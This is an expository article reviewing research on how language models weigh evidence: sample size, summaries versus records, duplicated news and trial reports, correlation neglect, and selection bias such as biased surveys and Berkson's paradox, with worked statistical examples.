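The models often gave unsupported claims too much weight. When asked about the next 100 tosses, five of the six smaller models gave a source's stated probability as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses, and Llama-3.1-8B did not revise that probability at all. Under Li and colleagues' formula for an ideal listener, a claim from a source that is right 95% of the time should be worth only about two tosses in this experiment, because the new tosses often flatly contradict it.

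### Why the weight goes missing

Li and colleagues propose that these models recompute an estimate from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count of their evidence. The belief's weight depends on which information the model extracts from the text that time. A summary gives the proportion directly, so the model can repeat it without using the total.

Two experiments inside the models support this account. In one, the researchers let Llama-3.1-8B process a full record of 64 tosses but stopped it from attending to the first 48 when it predicted the next toss. The record's weight fell to 29% of its former value. In the other, they used a steering vector to give two 8-billion-parameter models the same prediction that a real record would have produced. Sixteen new tosses then removed at least three quarters of the vector's effect, compared with a little under 60% of the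 effect of a real record. A passage of the same length about a town library left the vector's effect in place, which shows that the new evidence, rather than the extra text, had removed it.

In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered belief survived new evidence at least as well as a natural one. This model has a partly different design, in which most layers carry a compressed state forward instead of looking back at all the earlier text. The re-reading account may not fit models with this design, but one example is not enough to tell whether the design is the reason.

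The models may lose the count because they never write it down, and writing it down did help. When the researchers let Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reason in writing before estimating the chance of heads on the next toss, they almost always wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. A record and a summary of 64 tosses were then both worth between 58 and 67 tosses, compared with between 16 and 107 without the reasoning.

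The models based their answers on the count they wrote, even when it was wrong. In one case Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%. Counting a long record also took many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). With a record of 64 tosses and 16 new ones, the median answer took between about 1,900 and 11,100 tokens, more than twice as many as with a summary.

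Current commercial models did much better than the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as worth 58 to 64, whether they were presented as a record or a summary, and Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as worth 66. GPT-6 Sol treated a record as worth 67 to 72 tosses but a summary as worth only 39 to 49. The comparison is not quite fair, because Opus 5.5 used a median of 156 reasoning tokens per answer, and nobody outside Anthropic can switch its reasoning off. Gemini and GPT-6 Sol ran with reasoning switched off, although Gemini still used some on 5% of prompts. All three gave a source's claim a weight of only 0.7 to 2.1 tosses, close to the ideal. At least two of the leading models can therefore now weigh simple evidence, but many open models still cannot when they answer directly.

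### Real findings, one at a time

Most evidence is harder to count than coin tosses. A biologist studying a drug's effect on one type of cell may have one result for that drug in a different type of cell and another for a related drug in the right type, and no formula gives the number of observations each is worth. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such cases, called EDB-Bio. It contains about 96,000 hypotheses about how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits.

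For each hypothesis, the researchers held back the experiment that directly tested it. The model saw up to 16 related findings and stated the probability that the missing experiment supported the hypothesis. One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib increases the activity of a particular gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. In the related findings, the drug reduced the gene's activity in lung cells and increased it by a similar amount in skin cells. The held-back experiment did find an increase. To study how beliefs changed, the researchers also showed models the same hypotheses with no findings, then one, then two, and so on.

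They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(p − θ)²,

where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the hypothesis holds up and 0.64 if it does not. Half of the benchmark's hypotheses hold up, so a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always answers 50% scores 0.25.

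Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both reasoning at high effort, ranked the hypotheses much better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But the probabilities they assigned were less accurate than the constant forecast, with Brier scores of 0.277 and 0.288.

### Probabilities too low, updates too large

The stated probabilities were mostly too low, meaning that the hypotheses held up more often than the models predicted. Igoe and colleagues describe the models as underconfident, though such models are also too confident that the hypotheses are false.

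The way the researchers built the benchmark may be part of the reason. They chose the hypotheses so that half would hold up, but in the source data for two of the three areas, only about 9% or 10% of results are positive. A model that used these base rates would give low probabilities. Suppose it correctly gives a probability of 25% in a setting where 10% of hypotheses hold up. Balancing the set so that half hold up multiplies the odds by nine, so the correct probability becomes 75%.

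Opus 5's scores fit this explanation. It did best in the third area, genetic associations, where the source is a catalogue of mostly positive published results. It scored 0.202 there, easily beating the constant forecast, compared with 0.338 on drug effects and 0.292 on gene dependence. GPT-5.6 Sol also did best on genetic associations, but by a small margin, and it did not beat the constant forecast. Telling models to start from a probability of 50% improved calibration only modestly and worsened their ranking of hypotheses. Base rates therefore explain some of the poor scores, but probably not all.

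Igoe and colleagues also checked whether each finding moved the models by the right amount. They compared the change in a model's stated odds with the change in how often hypotheses held up, among cases where the model started from similar beliefs. The slope β summarizes this comparison on a logarithmic scale. A β of 1 means updates are the right size on average. If β is 0.5, a finding that leads the model to quadruple its odds typically justifies only doubling them.

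Every model had a β below 1, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so all of them tended to overreact. The lowest β was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without reasoning. When this model raised its odds tenfold, the evidence justified raising them by only about a third. For models that write out their probabilities, some of the apparent overreaction is noise. Their stated probabilities vary from one run to the next, and these random changes look like updates that the evidence did not justify.

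A model can give probabilities that are too low and still react too strongly, because the first error concerns where its beliefs sit and the second concerns how far they move. Suppose half of a set of hypotheses are true, but a model starts at 10% for each. A favourable finding makes it multiply the odds by four, and an unfavourable one makes it divide them by four:

| | Model's probability | Share that are true |
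|---|---|---|
| Before any finding | 10% | 50% |
| After a favourable finding | 31% | 60% |
| After an unfavourable finding | 3% | 40% |

The model's probability is too low in every row. It also updated too much on the favourable finding, which should have multiplied the odds by only 1.5. The starting point of 10% and the size of the updates are separate errors, so correcting one would not fix the other.

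For the same reason, the benchmark's artificial balance cannot explain the overreaction. A wrong base rate multiplies the odds by the same factor before and after a finding, so this factor cancels out when we compare the two.

The two commercial models did better at combining findings. Igoe and colleagues showed each model a supporting result, an invented opposing result of equal size, and then both together. The pair should change the log odds by the sum of the two separate changes. The odds implied by the models' answers were off by about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 43% for Opus 5, and a factor of nearly six for Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning.

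### Training on a proper scoring rule

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. If someone thinks a hypothesis has probability q but states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. Absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, does not have this property. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance of happening minimizes their expected absolute error by forecasting 100%.

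Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to state probabilities, with a reward of 1 minus the squared error, and called the trained models Ibis0. In the version that answers without reasoning, training improved the Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193, AUROC from 0.661 to 0.773, and β from 0.13 to 0.89. The trained model's updates were close to the right size, and its forecasts were better than those of the much larger commercial models.

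Better forecasts did not always come with better updates. Another version of Ibis0, trained with a different proper scoring rule, outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text. It had the best Brier score (0.177) and the best AUROC (0.820), but a β of only 0.41. This version always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so random variation cannot explain its overreaction.

It is less clear how much of the gain would carry over to other subjects. When the researchers trained this direct-output version on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in matching probabilities to frequencies, but essentially none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement that carried over may come partly from the model learning that about half of the hypotheses are true. That proportion holds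 in all three areas of the benchmark but seldom in a laboratory.

A simple correction brought much of the same benefit. Shifting and scaling the log-odds of Opus 5's probabilities, using two numbers fitted to past cases, lowered its Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200. The method requires past cases from the same area with known outcomes, which a user asking a chatbot for advice rarely has.

### Patients who get worse and patients who improve

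Models may also react more strongly to evidence in one direction than in the other. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested this on the hospital records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the risk that each patient would need mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. They then added invented readings that were better or worse than the last real ones, while keeping the patient's history and the model's previous assessment fixed. A strong change, for example, raised or lowered the breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute and blood oxygen by 7 percentage points.

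| Change in readings | Rise in risk after worsening | Fall in risk after improvement | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points | −0.03 |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points | +0.06 |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points | +0.16 |

The estimates nearly always moved in the right direction, and they moved further when the change was stronger. But worsening moved them more than improvement did. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since a risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. The last column adjusts for this by dividing each change by the most the estimate could have moved in that direction. The result is positive when the response to worsening is stronger, as it still was for moderate and strong changes but not for subtle ones.

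However, the adjustment itself shifts the score, depending on the starting risk. Suppose a patient's risk is 20%, and equally strong evidence either multiplies or divides the odds by four. The risk then rises to 50%, which is 38% of the distance to 100%, or falls to 6%, which is 71% of the distance to zero. A perfect reasoner would therefore score −0.33, or +0.33 if the starting risk were 80%. Among the patients with the lowest starting risk, the model scored +0.32 for strong changes, so the adjustment can't easily explain its stronger reaction to bad news there. The small positive scores among patients at higher risk are much weaker evidence of a bias.

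Changes of the same size in opposite directions also may not be equally informative. A drop in blood oxygen from 95% to 88% is alarming, while a rise from 95% towards 100% tells a doctor little. A good clinician might therefore also respond more to worsening than to improvement of the same size. The experiment shows that the model's updates are lopsided, but it doesn't establish exactly how lopsided they should be.

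A second experiment changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising this estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. The prompt already summarized the patient's readings from the previous 24 hours, which covered the whole stay up to that point. The earlier estimate should therefore have had almost no effect on the new one, and giving it weight risks counting the same evidence twice.

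Zeng and Zhang also gave eight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters their own previous assessments. Average absolute error rose in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. In Qwen3-8B, which had the largest increase, the previous assessment made 46% of later forecasts worse and 30% better. But absolute error is not a proper score, and seeing the earlier assessment raised this model's estimates by 9.5 points on average. At most half of the forecasts concerned patients who did need ventilation in time, so any general rise in the estimates would make at least as many forecasts worse as better. The Brier score hardly changed, from 0.281 to 0.284. The fixed-data experiment is better evidence that earlier estimates have too much influence, though it covers only Qwen3-8B, which was poor at the task itself, with an AUROC of about 0.54.

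### From coin tosses to advice

The coin experiment has an exact right answer, unlike the biological and medical tests, so a model that gives 64 tosses the weight of 9 is wrong regardless of any judgment about biology or medicine. The experiment is also quite similar to some everyday questions. Customer ratings, survey answers and success rates are all counts, so a model that can add up heads and tails should be able to add up good and bad reviews.

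Written reasoning helps less, though, when the evidence is of different kinds, as it usually is in real advice. It corrected the coin estimates because the models could count the tosses and add them. When Li and colleagues gave the same three reasoning models a source's claim instead of a count, the models used various methods. After seeing new tosses, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the claim, Qwen3-32B most often calculated how likely the source was to be right, and Qwen3.5-122B most often mixed the claim with the tosses in proportion to the source's past accuracy. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned at length about the biological findings and still overreacted to them. Good results with coins are therefore weak evidence that a model will give the right weight to a mixture of studies, expert opinions and personal experience.

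The coin results apply most directly to a model's notes. An assistant that works on a long task may replace earlier material with a summary to save space. Suppose its notes say that 75% of customers prefer a new packaging design, and then 16 more customers reply, only 4 of whom prefer it. If the 75% came from 9 of 12 customers, the estimate should fall to 47%. If it came from 900 of 1,200, it should stay at 74%. The assistant can't tell which answer is right if its notes give only the percentage. If they also include how many customers were asked, it has the information it needs, but it still has to calculate with that number, which many of the open models failed to do unless they first reasoned in writing.

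## Counting the same evidence more than once

The number of observations measures the amount of evidence only if each observation adds something new. When ten newspapers print the same agency story about a drug trial, a reader has ten reports of one study. If the trial's result was a fluke, all ten reports repeat it, so together they should count as one report.

### What a repeated report is worth

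Many reports are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Two papers may describe different outcomes in the same patients, or two surveys may use the same badly worded question. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n observations each have standard deviation s, and every pair has correlation ρ, the squared standard error of their average is

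s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

For m independent observations it is s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be as informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reports. With a correlation of 1, they are worth one. The effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so adding more reports soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reports are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

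The same arithmetic applies to reviews of research. Suppose two reviews each average ten equally large trials, and eight of the trials appear in both. The correlation between the two averages is 0.8, so together they provide only as much evidence as 1.1 independent reviews. A reader who checks the lists of trials will find only 12 different trials among the 20 listed.

Ignoring the correlation can lead to extreme overconfidence. Suppose a yes-or-no report is right 65% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. One report of "yes" makes the probability of "yes" 65%. Someone who mistakes ten copies of that report for independent reports multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35 ten times and arrives at 99.8%.

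### Correlation neglect in people

Psychologists and economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants for accurate estimates of unknown numbers. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy signal of the number. One group of 47 people saw all four signals. Another 47 saw A's signal and three reports, each averaging A's signal with B's, C's or D's. They knew how the reports were calculated, so they could recover each missing signal by doubling the report and subtracting A's signal.

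In one task from a later version of the experiment, the four signals were 1,989, 781, 440 and 2,285, which average 1,374. The second group saw 1,989, 1,385, 1,214.5 and 2,137, which average 1,681. Anyone who averages the second group's numbers gives A's signal five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for fully correcting for the overlap, to 1, for taking the reports at face value. The median score was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the other group. Tripling the payments barely changed the results, but the median fell to 0 in a simpler version of the task. Most participants could do the arithmetic, and drawing their attention to the overlap greatly improved their estimates, so the main difficulty was noticing the problem.

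People do not make the mistake in every setting. In an experiment reported in *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018), participants saw results from two lotteries, knew whether the payoffs were correlated, and then put a value on one of the lotteries. The experiment found no correlation neglect of the kind it tested for.

### One document or four

When a chatbot searches the web or a company's files, the model usually receives the results as a list of separate records. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested whether the way text is divided into records affects the model's answer. They gave four small open models yes-or-no questions with evidence for both sides. The evidence for one side was four 40-word passages from a single document. They presented these passages as either one record or four, without changing the words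 or their order.

The study measured how much of the model's total probability for "Yes" and "No" went to the answer these passages favoured. Splitting the document into four records raised this share by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. In a second comparison, the passages came from four different sources, and merging them into one record lowered the share by 9 to 32 points. These results come from 39,168 trials in a larger programme of 104,402 on six models.

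Four records also have more headers, labels and separators than one, which might sway a model regardless of the text. In a control for this, every prompt had six numbered slots with the same headers and was padded to the same length. The 160 words either filled one slot, leaving three empty, or were split across four slots, with 40 words in each. The average effect fell from about 23 points to about 5. The effect was positive in all 16 comparisons, ranging from 0.6 to 13 points, but four of the confidence intervals included zero.

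Most of the original effect therefore seems to come from the extra packaging. The control may remove too much, though, because the empty slots were still labeled with their side. A model that counted labels would have gotten the same count in both versions.

The main prompts did not indicate which records came from the same document. A careful person might also have taken four records for four sources, so the fault there lies mostly with the software that split the document. But the models did little better when they had this information. In another test, showing one passage four times instead of once made six models choose its side 9 to 52 percentage points more often. Labeling the copies and telling the models to count them once reduced this increase by at most 11 points, and sometimes made it slightly larger.

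The effect of splitting also varied by model. When the records restated one advertising brief in different styles, splitting them helped the advertised product with three models and hurt it with Mistral-7B. The order of the records also mattered a great deal, so these models were not simply counting sources.

### Reprinted news and republished trials

Search results contain many copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most matches came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated content, and some from press releases.

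The researchers then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The models accepted the claims at these rates:

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
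| Three copies, with a note that they are one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Reprints show little except that several editors ran the story, so they should hardly affect belief. Yet Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted most of the claims after seeing reprints, and telling these models that the reports were all one story had no clear effect. Both models accepted claims less often after ten copies than after three, which again does not fit the idea that they simply count reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could add little.

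Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note and rejected every claim, including true ones. Without the note, it had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report. This was partly because it had to answer "true" or "false". When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the false claims after one report, 59% after three copies, and none after three copies with the note. All four models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence of how the leading ones behave.

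Repetition is less obvious in medical research, where one trial often leads to several papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim, such as "the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines", and the main paper from a trial that supports it. They then added either a later analysis of the same trial or a paper from a different trial.

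When asked directly which addition was independent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts for each of three drug claims. In a separate task that required it to assess the combined evidence, it wrongly marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each claim. It did identify exact repeats as duplicates, so the different text and title probably caused the error.

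This is the gap between knowing a rule and applying it unprompted, though three claims are a small sample. The error also concerns a label, and the test did not measure whether GPT-5.5 became too confident in the drug. A later analysis of the same patients can justify more confidence in a conclusion, for instance by following them for longer.

### Following the rule and getting a better answer

The instruction "count each source once" is correct only if later reports from a source add nothing. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how this instruction affects accuracy on puzzles in which a hidden state is 0 or 1 and two sources issue three reports each. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between errors in reports from the same source is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The prompt gives all these numbers and explains how the reports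 arise, so Bayes' rule gives an exact probability for the hidden state.

At the four levels of correlation, from lowest to highest, three agreeing reports from one source provide as much evidence as 3, 1.70, 1.27 and 1 independent reports. The effective sample size formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the middle two levels, since it is exact for averages but not for yes-or-no reports.

Without any special instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 double counted evidence: when a source's three reports were certain to agree, and so should have counted as one, it gave them the weight of 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna mostly gave the evidence too little weight, and about half its answers just repeated the probability stated before any reports.

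The researchers then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. The table shows how often they followed the rule when reports were independent, and how the instruction changed their error, meaning the average squared distance from the exact probability:

| Model | Answers matching the rule, independent reports | Change in error, independent reports | Change in error, fully correlated reports |
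|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 of 744 | +0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 of 744 | +0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 of 744 | +0.030 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 of 744 | −0.014 | −0.003 |

With independent reports, the rule discards four useful reports out of six. Opus 5.5 and Sol followed it perfectly and got worse answers. The extra error was about a third of a perfect reasoner's Brier score on these puzzles. Luna improved while largely ignoring the rule. Nearly all the answers that matched the rule's came in puzzles where the rule gave the starting probability, which Luna tended to repeat anyway. Haiku followed the rule almost equally well at both extremes of redundancy, but it improved only where the reports were redundant. Ranking the four models by obedience alone would almost reverse their ranking by how much their answers improved.

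A gentler instruction was to consider how the reports arose and avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It never raised the error by more than 0.0002, but with fully correlated reports it reduced Haiku's error by only 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the strict rule. The best instruction therefore depends on both the model and the evidence.

The near-perfect answers from Opus 5.5 and Sol also depended on information that users rarely have. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact correlation with a verbal description and withheld some of the other numbers, Opus 5.5 matched the full-information answer in only 319 of 998 puzzles, and Sol in 435. These mismatches don't necessarily show bad reasoning, since nobody could calculate the exact answer from that prompt.

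### Finding the common origin

Software can group reports by origin before a model reads them, and in medicine the identification numbers of registered trials make this practical. Krishna and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on two further claims, showing the trial numbers and instructing it to combine evidence by trial. False corroboration fell from four in five attempts to none for both claims, and the model still counted papers from a different trial as additional evidence. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with this help.

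News articles have no such number, so software has to infer their origin from the text. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each detected group of copies. The model then accepted 9% of the copied lies, down from more than half, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Their text-matching program found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded.

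A second program caught most of the reworded articles by checking whether the later article contained new names, dates or figures. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports of the same event. But it caught just 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details. Neither program can detect when two outlets have agreed to publish the same lie separately.

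No program can always tell from the text alone whether two reports are independent, as Liu and colleagues prove formally. Two witnesses may write the same sentence independently, or one may copy the other, and the text is the same either way. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where the information came from. Counting citations does not help either, because an answer that cites two reprints of one article has two sources but only one origin. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), which grades the answers of AI search tools, therefore scores the number of sources separately from their independence.

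The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical studies, tells reviewers to link the papers from each trial and keep the useful information in all of them, rather than discard all but one. A matching trial number shows that two papers share patients, but not how much the second paper adds, which depends on the claim. A new analysis of side effects may add little evidence about whether a drug prevents migraines, but it may be the best evidence on whether the drug is safe.

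## Samples that do not represent the population

Evidence can mislead even when no report is repeated, if it comes from people who do not represent the population. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not selection bias, which skews each new batch of data in the same direction.

Suppose the chain of shops emails all 12,000 of its customers about the new packaging design, and exactly half of them prefer it. Of the customers who prefer the new design, 15% reply, compared with only 5% of those who prefer the old one. The chain receives 900 votes for the new design and 300 for the old one, so 75% of the replies favour the new design. The usual 95% interval, 73% to 77%, is far from the true figure of 50%.

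### How much a biased sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the difference between a sample's average and the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population observed, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and an indicator that is 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. In the email survey, f is 0.1, so the square root is 3. The population is evenly split, so σ is 0.5, and ρ is 1/6. Multiplying the three gives 0.25, the 25-point error.

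The formula only rearranges the definition of an average, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully. The error equals the covariance between being observed and the outcome, divided by f. Being observed is a yes-or-no variable with a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives Meng's expression.

A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to the error above gives the effective sample size:

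m = f / ((1 − f)ρ²).

For the email survey, m is 4, so using its 75% as the estimate for all customers is, on average, as accurate as asking four customers chosen at random.

Even a much smaller correlation can make a large survey unreliable. Using a large study of the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump. Suppose 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, answer a poll with that correlation. The error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The effective sample size is 0.01/(0.99 × 0.005²), or about 400 people. The usual formula, which ignores the correlation, gives a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point for 2.3 million answers.

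Meng calls this correlation "seemingly minuscule", and at such a low response rate it is larger than it looks. If voters are evenly split, it means about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. His supporters are then roughly a tenth less likely to answer, which is an ordinary difference between two groups.

Population size matters for a biased sample, although it hardly affects a random one. The error of a biased sample is about ρ√N times the standard error of a random sample of the same size, where N is the population size. If the correlation ρ is 0.005, a 1% sample is off by about 8 standard errors in a population of 2.3 million and by about 76 in one of 230 million. In a random sample, ρ is only about 1/√N, so the population size cancels out. As expected, Meng found in the election data that the more voters a state had, the further its actual result tended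 to fall outside the survey's interval.

Unrepresentative samples can also bias companies' measurements of how well their AI systems work. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used chatbot conversations in which users had graded every response. The researchers made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online opt-in survey. It persisted as the samples grew, while the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average fell well below 95%. Companies risk this error when they grade mainly the conversations that users complained about.

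### When selection creates a pattern

Selection can distort relationships as well as averages. In Berkson's paradox, it creates an association between two things that are unrelated in the population. Suppose 400 restaurants open in a city, and the quality of their food has nothing to do with their location:

| Restaurants | Opened | Still open after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Good food, good location | 100 | 90 |
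| Good food, poor location | 100 | 60 |
| Poor food, good location | 100 | 60 |
| Poor food, poor location | 100 | 10 |

At the start, half of the restaurants with good food have a good location, and so do half of those with poor food. Five years later, 60% of the surviving restaurants with good food have a good location, compared with 86% of those with poor food. This difference arises only because restaurants with poor food seldom survive without a good location, but a visitor might conclude that cooks in good locations make less effort. The classic example is a hospital, where two unrelated illnesses can seem related because either one can lead to admission. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark of causal reasoning, includes such a hospital scenario.

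The same table illustrates survivorship bias, which comes from studying only the cases that passed a selection process. Of the 220 surviving restaurants, 68% have good food, compared with 50% of those that opened. Calculating how much good food helps a restaurant survive also requires data on the closures. With those included, 75% of the restaurants with good food survived, compared with 35% of the others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied damage to aircraft in the Second World War. The damage on returning aircraft showed where a plane could be hit and still fly.

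In finance, the missing cases are often firms that went bankrupt or left the stock exchange. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that their absence can also distort tests of language models. If researchers write forecasting questions in hindsight about firms that still exist, the test leaves out the failures that a risk manager most needs to predict, and the models' scores come out too high.

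Online reviews also come from a selected group, which limits the earlier advice to trust an average based on nine hundred reviews more than one based on four. Nine hundred reviews give a precise estimate of what reviewers think, but other buyers may think differently. According to research summarised in *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), emails asking customers for reviews make ratings less extreme and bring in more people with moderate experiences. Two products with identical ratings may therefore differ in quality if only one seller sends such emails.

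### What the data cannot reveal

Analysts can correct some selection bias by reweighting. Suppose regulars make up half of all customers, as in the earlier example, but 900 of 1,200 respondents. If 75% of the regulars and 40% of the others like the new design, the raw result is 66%. Weighting the two groups equally lowers it to the true figure of 57.5%. This works if the respondents in each group are typical of that group.

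Reweighting fails when people's opinions affect whether they answer, as in the email survey. Nothing in those 1,200 replies shows that supporters were three times as likely to respond. Comparing one half of the replies with the other does not reveal the bias, since both halves share it. Correcting it requires information from outside the replies, either facts about how the data arose or background knowledge.

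In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could use its background knowledge to spot relationships distorted by an unrepresentative sample. They used an algorithm to select rows from 200 datasets that exaggerated, weakened or reversed the relationship between some feature and the outcome. They then fitted a simple statistical model to the selected rows, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the coefficients, which express how strongly each feature predicts the outcome, and asked it to name the most suspicious ones.

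Across 300 such samples, Haiku's top five included 37.4% of the five coefficients that had changed most, compared with 16.8% for random guessing. It did best on exaggerated relationships (42.7%) and worst on weakened ones (32.7%). Haiku therefore had some relevant knowledge but missed most of the distortions. The prompt asked for suspicious coefficients, so the test did not measure whether Haiku would notice a problem unprompted. Relying on background knowledge is also risky, because a model that distrusts every surprising coefficient will reject true discoveries.

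The study found that conventional prediction methods did much worse after training on the distorted samples, with AUROC falling by 0.18 to 0.24 on average. These figures do not measure the harm that ordinary convenience samples do, because the algorithm chose rows to cause distortion and the researchers discarded samples that lowered performance by less than 0.1.

### People and models that take the sample as given

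People sometimes generalise from a case they know is unrepresentative. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a hardship story about a woman on welfare. According to *Biased sampling*, a Changing Minds web page on psychological research, they told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group nothing about how typical she was. The story influenced readers' opinions of welfare recipients in general even when they knew she was atypical, and what they were told about her typicality made little difference.

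Some influence is reasonable, because a story can teach readers how the welfare system works, and that applies to typical recipients too. But the label should still have mattered, because most recipients are better off than a woman whose case is unusually bad, so her story is weak evidence about them.

Psychologists call this pattern metacognitive myopia. People use the information in front of them quite accurately but seldom ask where it came from. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that language models do the same. In their account, a model closely tracks the patterns in its training text and prompt but lacks the monitoring to detect an unsound sample and the control to correct for it.

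They derive five symptoms from this: models rely on invalid sources, treat repetition as evidence, neglect base rates, favour whatever is mentioned most, and confuse levels of aggregation (as in Simpson's paradox). In one of their examples, programming forums mostly contain answers from people who thought they knew the solution, because those who did not know had no reason to post. The training data therefore contains few examples of "I don't know", and a model trained on it may invent a software package when asked a rare question.

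A question can also bias the sample. Suppose the press has published twice as much praise and criticism of the governing party as of the opposition. A voter who asks a chatbot for each party's advantages will mostly get points in favour of the government, and one who asks for disadvantages will mostly get points against it. The same coverage can support opposite impressions because each question draws on a different part of it.

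The paper reports no experiments, so all of this is argument. Scholten and colleagues say other studies have repeatedly documented the first three symptoms, while the last two are predictions that researchers have hardly tested. Much of the cited evidence concerns social stereotypes, such as the tendency to associate prestigious professions with men even more strongly than employment figures justify. The theory can explain that tendency, but so can several others. Scholten and colleagues accept that their theory does not cover every bias and that model design and training also matter.

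Their claim that models lack monitoring and control is too strong for current systems. In Shao and colleagues' puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol corrected almost perfectly for overlapping reports once the prompt explained how they arose. The evidence better fits a narrower version of the theory, in which models can often correct for a flawed sample but may not do so without a reminder. GPT-5.5 behaved this way with the overlapping trial papers in Krishna and colleagues' test.

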